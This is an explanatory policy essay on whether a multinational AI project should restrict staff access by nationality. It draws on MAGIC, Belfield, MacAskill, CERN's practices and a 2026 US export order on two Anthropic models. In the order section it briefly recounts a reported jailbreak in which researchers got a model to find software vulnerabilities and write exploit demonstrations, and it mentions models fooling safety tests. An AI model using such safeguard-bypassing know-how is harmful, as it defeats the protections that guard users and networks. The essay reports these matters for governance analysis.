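# Dividing access by nationality inside a joint AI project

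## Joint AI projects and the dispute over who may see what

A joint AI project is an AI development programme that more than one government sponsors, staffs and oversees. The host state is the member on whose territory, or under whose law, the main computers and staff operate. From the first day, the people who run the project have to decide which staff may read which files. This is awkward because engineers from the other members are foreigners in the host state, working on a system that several governments may come to regard as vital to their security.

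The project could adopt a nationality rule, which grants or refuses access according to citizenship, as a US order of June 2026 did for two commercial AI models. It could also open its files to all staff, much as the European physics laboratory CERN shares its research, or divide them by task, regardless of nationality. Or it could try to find a way to let people check a file without being able to copy it.

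### What there is to steal

A trained model consists of weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. They are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. A thief therefore avoids the large cost of training it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the amortised cost of one frontier training run at $10–100 million, with total costs nearer $1 billion, and expected the figure to reach $10–100 billion within a decade if the trend held. The thief also escapes any rules that came with the model and can train it further to remove its safeguards. A partner that hosts the model can cheat without stealing anything, because the weights are already on its machines and it can run the model for purposes that the other members never agreed to.

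Training code and data are the programs, methods and material developers use to train a model. Someone who steals them can build the next model, which matters more in the long run than having a copy of today's, because that copy will go out of date. The thief still needs chips, but fewer as methods improve. A cheating partner could use the shared methods to run a private project, or tamper with the shared data to bias the joint model in its own favour.

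Safety findings are results about a model's dangers and faults, including test scores, incident reports and methods for detecting misbehaviour. An outsider who reads them learns where the model is weak, such as which requests get past its safeguards or which tests it can fool. With partners, the main worry is that they may withhold findings. A member that alone knows of a serious fault can keep quiet and let the others approve a release, or it can exploit the fault.

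Some safety findings also help people build stronger systems. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) give an example in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Researchers might look for ways to get the same ability out of a smaller opaque model, because a smaller opaque part is easier to keep within bounds. Applying the same technique to the largest models could greatly increase their capability. The paper therefore proposes that the consortium vet its research before sharing it with other researchers, including those from its own member countries.

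### Why governments would build together

Given these difficulties, a capable state might prefer to build alone, and the case for a joint project starts from what other states would then fear. Much of the writing concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the philosopher William MacAskill defines in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. He argues that if one country develops AGI first and alone, the rest risk total disempowerment.

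The leading country could promise to share the benefits and never to use the system against anyone. But it would only have to keep that promise once it had the system, and by then nobody may be able to enforce it. A sincere government also can't easily prove its sincerity, since an insincere one would make the same promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a precedent. Britain and Canada gave it research and scientists, but as Belfield notes, the United States excluded them from decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war.

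Shared control replaces the promise by giving members votes, staff positions and perhaps physical control of some of the hardware before the system exists, while the leader still needs their help. The machines that make advanced chips come from the Netherlands, the leading chip factories are in Taiwan, and a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars is easier for several governments to share. Belfield thinks these resources give allies real bargaining power, but he doubts that they could run a convincing rival project without the United States, partly because the East Asian allies depend on it for their defence.

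Belfield also argues that a single government could hide the start of a large training run fairly well, but a joint project would find that harder because it has to tell its members when the run will start, how long it will last, and how much computing and which datasets it will use. The project could also share some of this information with adversaries to reassure them that no surprise attack is coming.

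This argument works only if the members' own people know these things. If a government has a seat on the board but none of its nationals can open the logs or the datasets, it has to take the host's word for what the project is doing, which is what it joined the project to avoid.

### Three proposals

MAGIC is the most sweeping of the designs. It would be the only institution that could lawfully develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a ban on large training runs everywhere else. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine powerful states such as the United States and China championing it, with an early and credible commitment that every other country may join. They propose no voting formula and set aside whether governments would agree to the ban.

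The MAGIC proposal is much more definite about security. MAGIC would sit in a neutral location, cut off from the internet, and its scientists would work in compartments. A compartment is information open only to a named group, whatever clearance other people hold. Compartments are usually combined with need-to-know, the rule that a cleared person sees only what the assigned task requires. The consortium would also use strict vetting, which means checking a person's conduct, contacts and finances before and during access. Scientists who disclosed secrets could go to prison.

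Hausenloy and colleagues concede that including more countries may conflict directly with security. They propose broad participation in the ban but narrow participation in the most advanced research, with selection based on expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and, as far as possible, international representation. They say a country with nobody inside would still have reason to join, because it would share in the economic benefits and in a safer world. That may be true, but such a country would have no direct way of finding out whether the people inside were keeping to the terms, and it would have to place a lot of trust in them because the project would have a world monopoly.

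In a proposal dated September 2024 and posted in July 2025, Belfield describes a partnership between the US government, its allies and private companies. He envisions the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European allies, such as the Netherlands or France, as members. He excludes adversaries because he considers the risk of espionage and theft too high. He considers several voting schemes but expects none to be adopted, since each could produce gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. He thinks the US government would more likely make the decisions and notify or consult the others, who could withdraw if they disliked the result.

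The computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would run the physical, cyber and personnel security. According to Belfield, many government facilities require citizenship, or even birth in the country, and turn away people with close friends or family in hostile states. Vetting can cover finances, sexual preferences and drug habits. Staff may need permission to attend a conference abroad, and they often work in small windowless rooms without their phones. Belfield expects such rules to hurt recruitment and slow research. He also thinks that secrecy leaves fewer people able to point out mistakes, and he blames it in part for Cold War panics such as the "missile gap", an imagined Soviet lead that encouraged arms racing.

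Belfield doesn't spell out how a rule requiring citizenship of the host country would apply to a project among partners. Taken literally, it would exclude the allies' scientists. They would need an exception, and the dispute would then be about how much access it gave them. The same question arises over access to the trained model outside the project's facilities. Belfield sketches two options. In one, users in every member country send their requests to a central system. In the other, licensed bodies in each country receive the weights themselves and are monitored to stop them from copying the file or retraining the model in dangerous ways.

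Among private, national and allied projects, Belfield ranks the national project first for security and the allied one second. He ranks the allied project first for safety and resistance to misuse, partly because it has several decision-makers. These rankings are his judgements rather than measurements, but they imply that involving more governments makes a project harder to abuse and also harder to keep secret.

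MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", published in January 2026, takes its name from the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The proposed project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to making chips (he suggests the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries, including China, could buy in later. He leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make China more likely to join.

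Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that respect the project's rules, whether or not they join, and the remaining 23% would be sold in stages, with companies allowed to buy but not to vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so with nine founders the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight. The draft treaty at the end of the note keeps only the two-thirds vote. The other members could block the United States on major decisions but could not overrule it, because together they would hold less than half the votes.

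The major decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and what values developers should train into it. Under the draft treaty, those values should rule out loyalty to any single country or person. The list does not include which staff may read which files, so that would presumably count as an ordinary decision, which the United States can make alone. This fits the plan's intention, which Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes as giving other countries influence over a small number of choices while the US runs the project day to day.

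MacAskill takes the danger of American defection seriously. Half of the data centres would stand outside the United States, the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches, and the founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights. These physical safeguards would work even if no foreign engineer ever read the code. But a government would still need a reason to use them, and if the host were cheating secretly, the evidence would be in the project's files.

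MacAskill also lists "More actors, which could make infosecurity harder" among the drawbacks compared with a purely American government project. He says little about how to vet or divide the staff, beyond asking for very strong security. The note is a work in progress, and he expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would rather let people and governments around the world buy shares in AGI companies than have governments run a joint project. He relies on property law to protect the shareholders' stakes. Access would still be an issue, because the host government could insist on vetting technical staff as a precaution against espionage, and a foreign shareholder would see even less of the files than a foreign partner.

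### What exists so far

No government has built any of these designs. The closest project is the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit research laboratory that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. It starts with more than €1 billion, including €800 million that private partners have pledged over five years, according to the French presidency's press release *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). The participating countries plan to add 100 million hours of chip time a year. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027.

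This is a joint project only loosely. Several governments sponsor it, but its founders want open science, and nothing in the announcement suggests shared control over a decisive technology. It is also small, since a hundred million chip-hours a year is about 11,400 chips running around the clock, while Belfield's projection for a frontier training run in 2030 calls for tens of millions of chips. Other recent diplomacy has concerned oversight. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Such a body would inspect models built by others, so it would not have to divide access to a model of its own.

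### Leaks and witnesses

A closed project with shared control would have to choose how to seat its people. Mixed staffing means placing nationals of several member states in the same teams. To a security officer this looks like a way of multiplying the routes by which secrets get out. Belfield says that one figure haunts the discussion: Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project. (He adds that several of the other spies were Americans.)

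A member government that worries about its partners can use the same staffing arrangement for mutual monitoring, in which members detect one another's violations through their own nationals on the staff. For example, a Dutch engineer might work on the team that prepares training data at an American site. If she can open the dataset, she could take part of it home, or a foreign service with a hold over her family could force her to. She could also notice that someone had added several thousand documents that teach the model to favour Washington. Denying her access would prevent the leak, but it would also keep her from noticing the added documents.

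## Access rules based on nationality, and the US order of June 2026

Applying a nationality rule means checking a person's passport against a list of acceptable countries, and requires no knowledge of the person's conduct, contacts or work. If a joint project lists all its member countries, the rule keeps outsiders out and treats colleagues alike. If it lists only the host state, the rule divides colleagues, as alliances do when they mark a file closed to foreign nationals. The Dutch engineer could open the training data under the longer list but not the shorter.

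Security offices usually combine nationality with other tests, so the tests are easy to confuse. Clearance depends on whether a government has investigated someone and found them trustworthy, and foreigners can hold clearances. Need-to-know depends on the task. An employer rule depends on whom a person works for. A US rule on communications technology, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, covers anyone anywhere who acts as an agent or employee of a foreign adversary, so an American could fall under it. A location rule depends on where the person is. Under the Justice Department definition in CustomsMobile's *§ 202.256*, a citizen of a "country of concern" who is in the United States counts as a US person, though the Commerce Department could treat the same person as foreign.

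### How showing a file becomes an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. Its definition of an export, in *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), covers sending items out of the country and also releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. BIS treats the second kind, called a "deemed export", as an export to the country where the person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to a German colleague in the same office, that legally counts as an export to Germany.

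The company needs a licence only if it would also need one to send the same information to the colleague's home country. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* justify the rule on the grounds that nothing discloses technical know-how more effectively than working side by side in a laboratory or on a factory floor. That seems right, and it applies fully to a joint project, whose staff would work together every day.

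Licensing is slow but distinguishes fairly well between individuals. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. The employee must not do the controlled work while the application is pending. Companies can release some controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals.

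Until June 2026 this system hardly applied to AI models. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have put model weights on the control list, but the government never enforced it, and Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

### The order and its lifting

Anthropic, an American AI company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Anthropic provided Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

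At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before the company exported or transferred either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located" (quoted in News Times, 2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this included its own foreign employees. The letter took effect at once and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

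Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for something. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letters require no public consultation.

Anthropic had no reliable way of checking its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included.

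Two weeks later Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos alone. His letter of 26 June, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quoted, exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list had more than 100 US institutions on it, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). In effect the letter added an employer rule to the nationality rule. A French analyst at an approved company could now use Mythos, but a French analyst at an unlisted one still needed a licence. (It also meant that Anthropic's foreign staff could use the model with fewer safeguards but not the one with more.)

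Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide the next day.

### Why the government acted

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) carries the account of Reuters reporters who saw his letter, which contained no specific evidence. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official added that another company had reported a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. The Washington Examiner reported a separate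 concern, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

The best argument for the order is that disclosure is hard to undo. If a jailbreak gives foreign services a tool for attacking American networks, officials can't wait for a long technical review while those services use it. The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes this as stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later. The law firm Mayer Brown doubts much of the order's legal reasoning but accepts, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the concern about foreign military intelligence a factual basis.

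Anthropic disputed the severity of this jailbreak. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) describes an open letter in which more than 100 cybersecurity specialists argued that Mythos was very good at such work but not uniquely so. They also thought it dangerous to take good tools away from defenders when Chinese models were only months behind.

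Anthropic's comparison is specific and other people can repeat it, while the government has not published its evidence. That favours Anthropic on the narrow question of what the jailbreak could do, but it doesn't settle whether officials were right to be cautious for a couple of weeks. During the negotiations, Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Lutnick's public explanation for lifting the order was vaguer. He wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

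Even if the government's account was right, citizenship was a strange way to divide the users. A jailbreak works for anyone who types it in, so an American criminal could have used it, and a foreign intelligence service could have used it through an American's account. The administration had first asked for a pause that would have applied to everyone. Officials probably turned to nationality because the power they had available was export law, which deals with foreigners.

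### The legal doubts

Most of the legal argument is about whether using a model amounts to receiving it. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the weights or source code. BIS stated in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it.

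Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this reply is unconvincing. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from it. It's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make chatting with a model a controlled release when the possibility of reconstructing source code doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release.

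Rozenshtein suggests a different route, in which some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to develop tools for cyberattacks. He considers the legal framework at least plausible. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, not just dangerous answers, and applied to every foreigner. The military intelligence regulation that Lutnick cited applies to particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use the regulation against all foreign persons, including Britons and Canadians.

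The procedure was also unusual. In a letter of 18 June, four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires for controls on emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, so admitting one foreign engineer can involve four departments. They don't have to sign off on "is informed" letters, which allowed Commerce to shut out all foreign engineers on its own.

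Kessler said the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, and he pointed to a Commerce testing centre as the body that does such work. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, arguing partly that it exceeded the department's powers.

These legal doubts would not help the foreign staff of a joint project very much. The doubts are strongest for customers, who only exchange messages with a model. Engineers who build a model handle its weights and source code, and Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control. A control on weights alone would not affect ordinary users, because the weights never leave the company's servers, but it would affect the company's foreign employees. He adds that it could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government.

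### What remains of the threat

The decision to lift the restrictions covered two models and set no general rule. According to reporting by The Information, cited in Just Security, officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models, but left the idea out of the 2 June executive order on AI because industry objected. That order instead set up a voluntary scheme for laboratories to show the government new models before release. When a congressman asked in July what would make the next laboratory cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

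The administration reportedly finished the details of the voluntary scheme in early August but declined to publish them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Companies therefore can't look up what would trigger another letter.

Other policies take approaches other than banning foreign staff. A week before the June letter, a presidential memorandum told security agencies to help AI companies, including with vetting their personnel, which would allow decisions about individuals rather than whole nationalities. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule Commerce issued in November, restricts chip supplies to foreign data centres serving companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, whatever the nationality of those companies' employees. It also formally removed the unenforced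 Biden-era regulation on weights. Foreign engineers can still work with weights without a licence, unless the information is subject to another control or a new letter.

### Hard cases

US export rules differ on how to treat people who have held more than one citizenship. If a Brazilian engineer becomes British and keeps both citizenships, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) generally treats her as British for deemed exports, because it goes by the citizenship or permanent residency acquired most recently. If her status is unclear, BIS looks at her family, professional and financial ties. The State Department's rule for military technology, in the text on CustomsMobile, counts every country whose citizenship she has ever held. In a project that included Britain but not Brazil, she would therefore count as a national of a member country under the Commerce rule,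 but also as a national of a non-member under the State rule. Commerce would generally treat a Briton who later became Brazilian as Brazilian, even though that person held the same two passports.

The Commerce Department no longer treats a Chinese-born engineer who becomes an American citizen as a foreign person, whatever ties to China remain. The same method would have classed the German-born spy Klaus Fuchs as British. A host could also require people to have been born in the country, but it would then be judging them by birthplace rather than citizenship.

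The American rule isn't purely a nationality rule, because it exempts foreigners with a green card, refugees and people granted asylum. This makes sense for a country that wants immigrants, but it would produce an odd result in a joint project. A French scientist who has moved to California permanently could read the files, but one sent by the French government for three years could not. For mutual monitoring, France needs the second scientist, who still answers to the French government.

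France could instead hire an American, who would be allowed to open the files because she would not be a foreign person, even on the French government's payroll. But the University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* explains that foreign governments and international organisations are themselves foreign persons. If she reported controlled details to Paris, that would be an export, and she could need an American licence. BIS has gone further in a case involving sanctions, advising that showing technology to an Indian on sabbatical from a blacklisted Indian organisation counted as giving it to the organisation.

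The same definition could cover the project as a whole. If the members set it up as an international organisation, it would be a foreign person, and an American company that gave it controlled weights would be exporting them, even if the project's computers were in Virginia.

AI agents raise a newer problem because software has no citizenship. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that deemed exports can include indirect use by foreign employees through agents and automated workflows. The sensible approach is therefore to check who is using the agent. Say a French employee tells a coding agent to fix a fault in training code that she may not read. She receives the code if the agent quotes it, but learns almost nothing if the agent reports only that it has fixed the fault. Under the ordinary deemed-export rule this difference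 should matter, because potential access isn't a release. If the agent ran on Mythos, the difference wouldn't have mattered under the June order, because using the model at all was enough to trigger the order.

Dividing access by nationality gets harder when an American starts an AI agent and a French colleague sends it instructions through a shared channel, because someone would have to trace each instruction and answer to a person. Just Security recommends that laboratories log the inputs and outputs of their internal models, since these models can produce controlled information that no file contains. The project could use the logs to find out who had learned what, though mostly after the fact.

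### What a similar order would do to a joint project

Anthropic shut out Americans as well as foreigners because it couldn't tell them apart. The order therefore hurt Americans, who complained loudly, and it lasted eighteen days. A joint project would have everyone's citizenship in its personnel files. It could comply with a similar order within the hour by closing the foreign accounts, while the host's staff kept working. The harm would fall almost entirely on the partners, so the host would face less pressure at home to end the exclusion, and it could last much longer.

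Such an order could also bypass the project's voting rules. In MacAskill's design, removing every foreign engineer should surely count as a major decision, which the United States could not take alone. But a Commerce Secretary acting under export law would be using a national power and would not need the board's approval, unless the founding treaty and American law took that power away. The partners could respond with the kill switches MacAskill wants to give them, but shutting down the whole project would be a drastic response to a dispute about staff.

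Moving the project abroad may not free it from American controls, which can still apply to American technology there. BIS's *Deemed exports* gives the example of a firm in one country that employs someone from another. Before showing that employee controlled American technology, the firm must obtain any licence it would need to send the technology to the employee's own country. A laboratory in the Netherlands using controlled American code might need a US licence to show that code to a German employee.

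While such an order lasted, the partners would have no staff watching the system. The host could spend weeks retraining the model, changing its data or running it for private purposes without their seeing it. The partners would lose this oversight whether the order came from a genuine security scare or a pretext, and they would have trouble telling which it was.

One possible remedy comes from Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which let named organisations bring in their foreign employees without separate licences. A joint project could start with a similar list covering the partner institutions and their staff. But Lutnick reserved the right to change his list "at any time", so the partners would want theirs written into the treaty, with a clause preventing the host from amending it alone.

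## The open laboratory: what CERN shares and why

Few of these disputes arise at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, because it keeps little secret. CERN intends to publish its results, so nobody has to decide which colleagues may see them.

The rule comes from CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which took effect in September 1954. Under Article II, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Governments can accept publication because the laboratory does no military work, and publication makes it harder to start such work quietly.

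Article III requires members to help people and scientific information move between them, but a member can withhold information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security. France can therefore belong to CERN and keep its nuclear weapons research secret. The same exemption would leave a large gap in an AI project, since a member with a private project would not have to share anything from it.

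Article VI of CERN's convention bars its staff from taking instructions from any government. If a joint AI project copied this clause, its member governments would have trouble using the project's employees to monitor one another. The Dutch government, for example, couldn't tell a Dutch engineer on the staff what to look for. The clause matters little for monitoring at CERN, because CERN publishes its research and the Dutch government can read it.

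### How researchers get in

Visitors do most of the research at CERN. In Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues' *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025), the physicist John Ellis says there are about 12,000 of them, from more than 100 countries. They come through their institutes, most of which are in member states, which have accepted the ban on military work. The other institutes are in countries that have signed agreements to use the results only for non-military purposes. Teams from India and Pakistan, and from Iran and the United States, have worked there on these terms.

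CERN does turn some institutes away. Ellis recalls that CERN broke off talks with two groups, one that worked on military lasers and one that worked on ballistic missiles. Some partner institutes do military research on the same campus, but a fence separates the military researchers from their civilian colleagues, and only the civilians may collaborate with CERN.

Openness also makes monitoring easier. If a member government suspects that someone has distorted a measurement, its physicists can check the analysis from inside the experiment, and any other physicist can read the paper, so the government needs no inspectors or special right of access. A member also gains little by cheating when everyone receives the results.

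But this only covers what happens at the laboratory. Ellis concedes that CERN finds it difficult to check whether every visiting scientist respects its peaceful mission. A visitor could go home and apply what she learned to a weapon, and no one could tell from the published papers. CERN can accept this risk because little in particle physics is directly useful to a weapons programme.

### Would the same rule work for AI?

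The argument for copying CERN has three premises:

1. Safety research goes faster when researchers share what they know.
2. Governments stop suspecting a project when they can read its work.
3. Talented researchers want to work somewhere open.

The conclusion is that a joint AI project should publish its work too.

The strongest claim is the one about safety research. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, points out in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the best safety engineer in the world helps only one project, which may not be the most advanced. Chatham House, a London policy institute, reports the related argument that companies may produce too few of the tools everyone needs, such as tests of a model's robustness and software for auditing it.

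This is a good reason to pool safety research, but researchers can do that without publishing the models. Brundage suggests letting outside scientists study the inner workings of the most capable models through specially designed interfaces or on the project's premises, so that they never receive a copy. (Some safety findings are also risky to publish.)

Publication would do less to remove suspicion in AI than it does in physics. It would reassure governments that feared being left out, because all of them would have the published model. But it would not show them that the project had published everything, since the host could release one model and secretly run a better one. A physics laboratory could also hold back a result, but it would gain little more than a head start on the next paper.

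Publishing weights also creates a danger that CERN never had to consider. CERN's physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012, but a paper giving its mass doesn't provide readers with a weapon, and the expensive accelerator stays in Geneva. In AI, the expensive machines produce a file that anyone can copy once it is published. If the model can find flaws in the software that runs a power grid, everyone who downloads it can use it to find them. The release is also permanent, as Brundage notes.

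The evidence on whether secrecy deters talented researchers is mixed. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, argues that academics have moved to AI companies largely to get enough computing power to test their ideas at scale. Many of those companies keep their best methods secret, so secrecy evidently doesn't put everyone off. But Alexander Glazov of DESY, a German physics laboratory, writes in the collection by Altmann and colleagues that many physicists chose their field because it was not military. That is a reason to keep an AI project civilian, but a civilian project can still keep secrets.

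So the argument justifies sharing a lot of safety research and may justify publishing weaker models, but not publishing the weights of the most capable ones.

### The break with Russia

CERN has excluded people despite its openness. Its Council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In December 2023 the Council decided to let CERN's cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus expire. CERN (2023) announced that it would end all relations with Belarusian institutions on 27 June 2024 and with Russian ones on 30 November 2024, but would continue to work with Russian and Belarusian nationals who had another affiliation.

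CERN restricted access by employer, not by nationality. *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (Physics Today, 2024) reports that about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia had worked at CERN before the invasion, several hundred of them from an international institute that CERN treated separately. About 90 scientists found posts in Europe or the United States and stayed, which a nationality rule would have prevented. Some had signed statements against the Russian government and would have been in danger at home.

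Deciding access by employer makes some sense for security, because a physicist paid by a Moscow institute depends on it in a way that a Russian working for a French institute doesn't. The Russian at the French institute may still have family in Moscow whom the authorities could threaten. The rule works badly for mutual monitoring, because if a joint AI project cut off a member's institutes but let its citizens stay under other employers, that member's government would lose the people who reported to it.

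The CERN Council (2022) separately considered the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, north of Moscow, an international organisation with 16 member countries, under the institute's own agreement, signed in 2010. The Council had already suspended Dubna's observer status and stopped each laboratory's scientists from sitting on the other's committees, according to *Council decides new measures for Russia and Belarus* in CERN Courier. But in June 2024 it decided to extend the cooperation. Swissinfo reported that a CERN spokesperson gave the institute's status as an international organisation as the reason. Existing projects could continue, but no new projects or people could be added.

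Borys Grynyov, who represents Ukraine on the Council, objected that Russia dominates the institute. The figures in Physics Today support him: Russia provides nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its employees. Two Russian physicists with similar jobs could thus get opposite treatment because one worked in Moscow and the other in Dubna. An employer rule can be as crude as a nationality rule, and a government can get around it by placing its people in an organisation with an international charter. (Russia also still takes part in the ITER fusion project, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026) describes.)

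Altmann and colleagues oppose the break. They point out that CERN's only earlier exclusion, of Serbia and Montenegro in 1993, carried out a binding decision of the UN Security Council. They also fear that some of the excluded scientists will turn to military research. Their opponents reply that Russian institutes have supported the war. Either way, the break shows that the members of an open laboratory can change their minds about who belongs even when no outside body requires it.

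The excluded institutes lost their place in the experiments, but their scientists can still read everything that CERN publishes. About 100 departing doctoral students also kept access to CERN's data for a year so that they could finish their theses. An AI project would find it harder to limit an exclusion in this way, because the partner would keep a working copy of the model if the project had published the weights, and could lose all use of it if the project had kept them secret.

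### Proposals that borrow CERN's name

Several proposals for a "CERN for AI" copy CERN's shared funding and large machines but not its rule on publication. Juijn and colleagues want European governments and companies to spend €30–35 billion over three years on a laboratory with two security tiers. Most research would sit in the lower tier, open to outside partners. The upper tier would cover models that passed a danger threshold, work on threats from AI, and some defensive technology. Its managers would restrict which employees could access the model weights, test staff for integrity, and run a programme against insider threats.

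The proposed laboratory would have an "adaptive" policy on releasing models. It could build on openly released models while these remained safe, but would develop its own closed ones if there were evidence that the next generation could help someone design a biological weapon. This seems sensible, but it is very different from CERN's rule, because CERN's founders promised publication in advance. This laboratory would decide as it went along, and would be most likely to close the models that partners most wanted to inspect.

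The same think tank published a more detailed plan a year later. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the most trusted partners be full members, who would vote and have access to upper-tier models, while partial members would be limited to less sensitive work. As models became more dangerous, the laboratory would move from publishing weights to licensing them to approved companies, and finally to running the models itself and selling only their outputs.

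They also warn against nationality requirements in hiring, which earlier European bodies imposed on themselves. That is hard to reconcile with having two kinds of membership. Suppose the laboratory hires an engineer from Brazil, and Brazil is only a partial member. If she can enter the vault, Brazil has a citizen in a place that its government may not enter. If she can't, the laboratory still has a nationality rule, but applies it after hiring.

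Brundage would start with more security than Juijn and colleagues, who would begin the upper tier at levels three and four of a five-level scale from the research institute RAND. He wants the project to protect its weights at level five, which is meant to withstand the most capable states, before it pools its methods for building stronger models. But he wants the project to be much less secretive about how it is run than about its weights because, like Belfield, he thinks secrecy hides mistakes and encourages racing. Outsiders would know how the project made decisions and who could change the model's behaviour, but they couldn't download the model.

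Chatham House examines a more modest proposal, in which the institution might only study safety and leave companies to build the most capable models. The institution would negotiate access to those models and their training data for its researchers. This would partly avoid the problem of a partner misusing a shared model, but the companies would still have secrets to protect. Chatham House notes that some tests may require researchers to copy a model, which could spread it before anyone had tested it adequately. It also worries that researchers in a separate institution would be further from the companies' daily work and so less able to notice risks.

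### Open to the world or open to the staff

CERN has both external openness, which lets anyone read the results, and internal openness, which lets staff read one another's work whatever their nationality or team. An AI project could have one without the other. Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, had almost no external openness but a good deal of internal openness, including a colloquium where its scientists discussed the work.

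Mutual monitoring requires openness only among the project's members. The Dutch engineer needs access to the training data, whether or not the public has it too. Publishing the model wouldn't be enough, because the host could release the finished weights to everyone and still keep the training data in a compartment she can't open.

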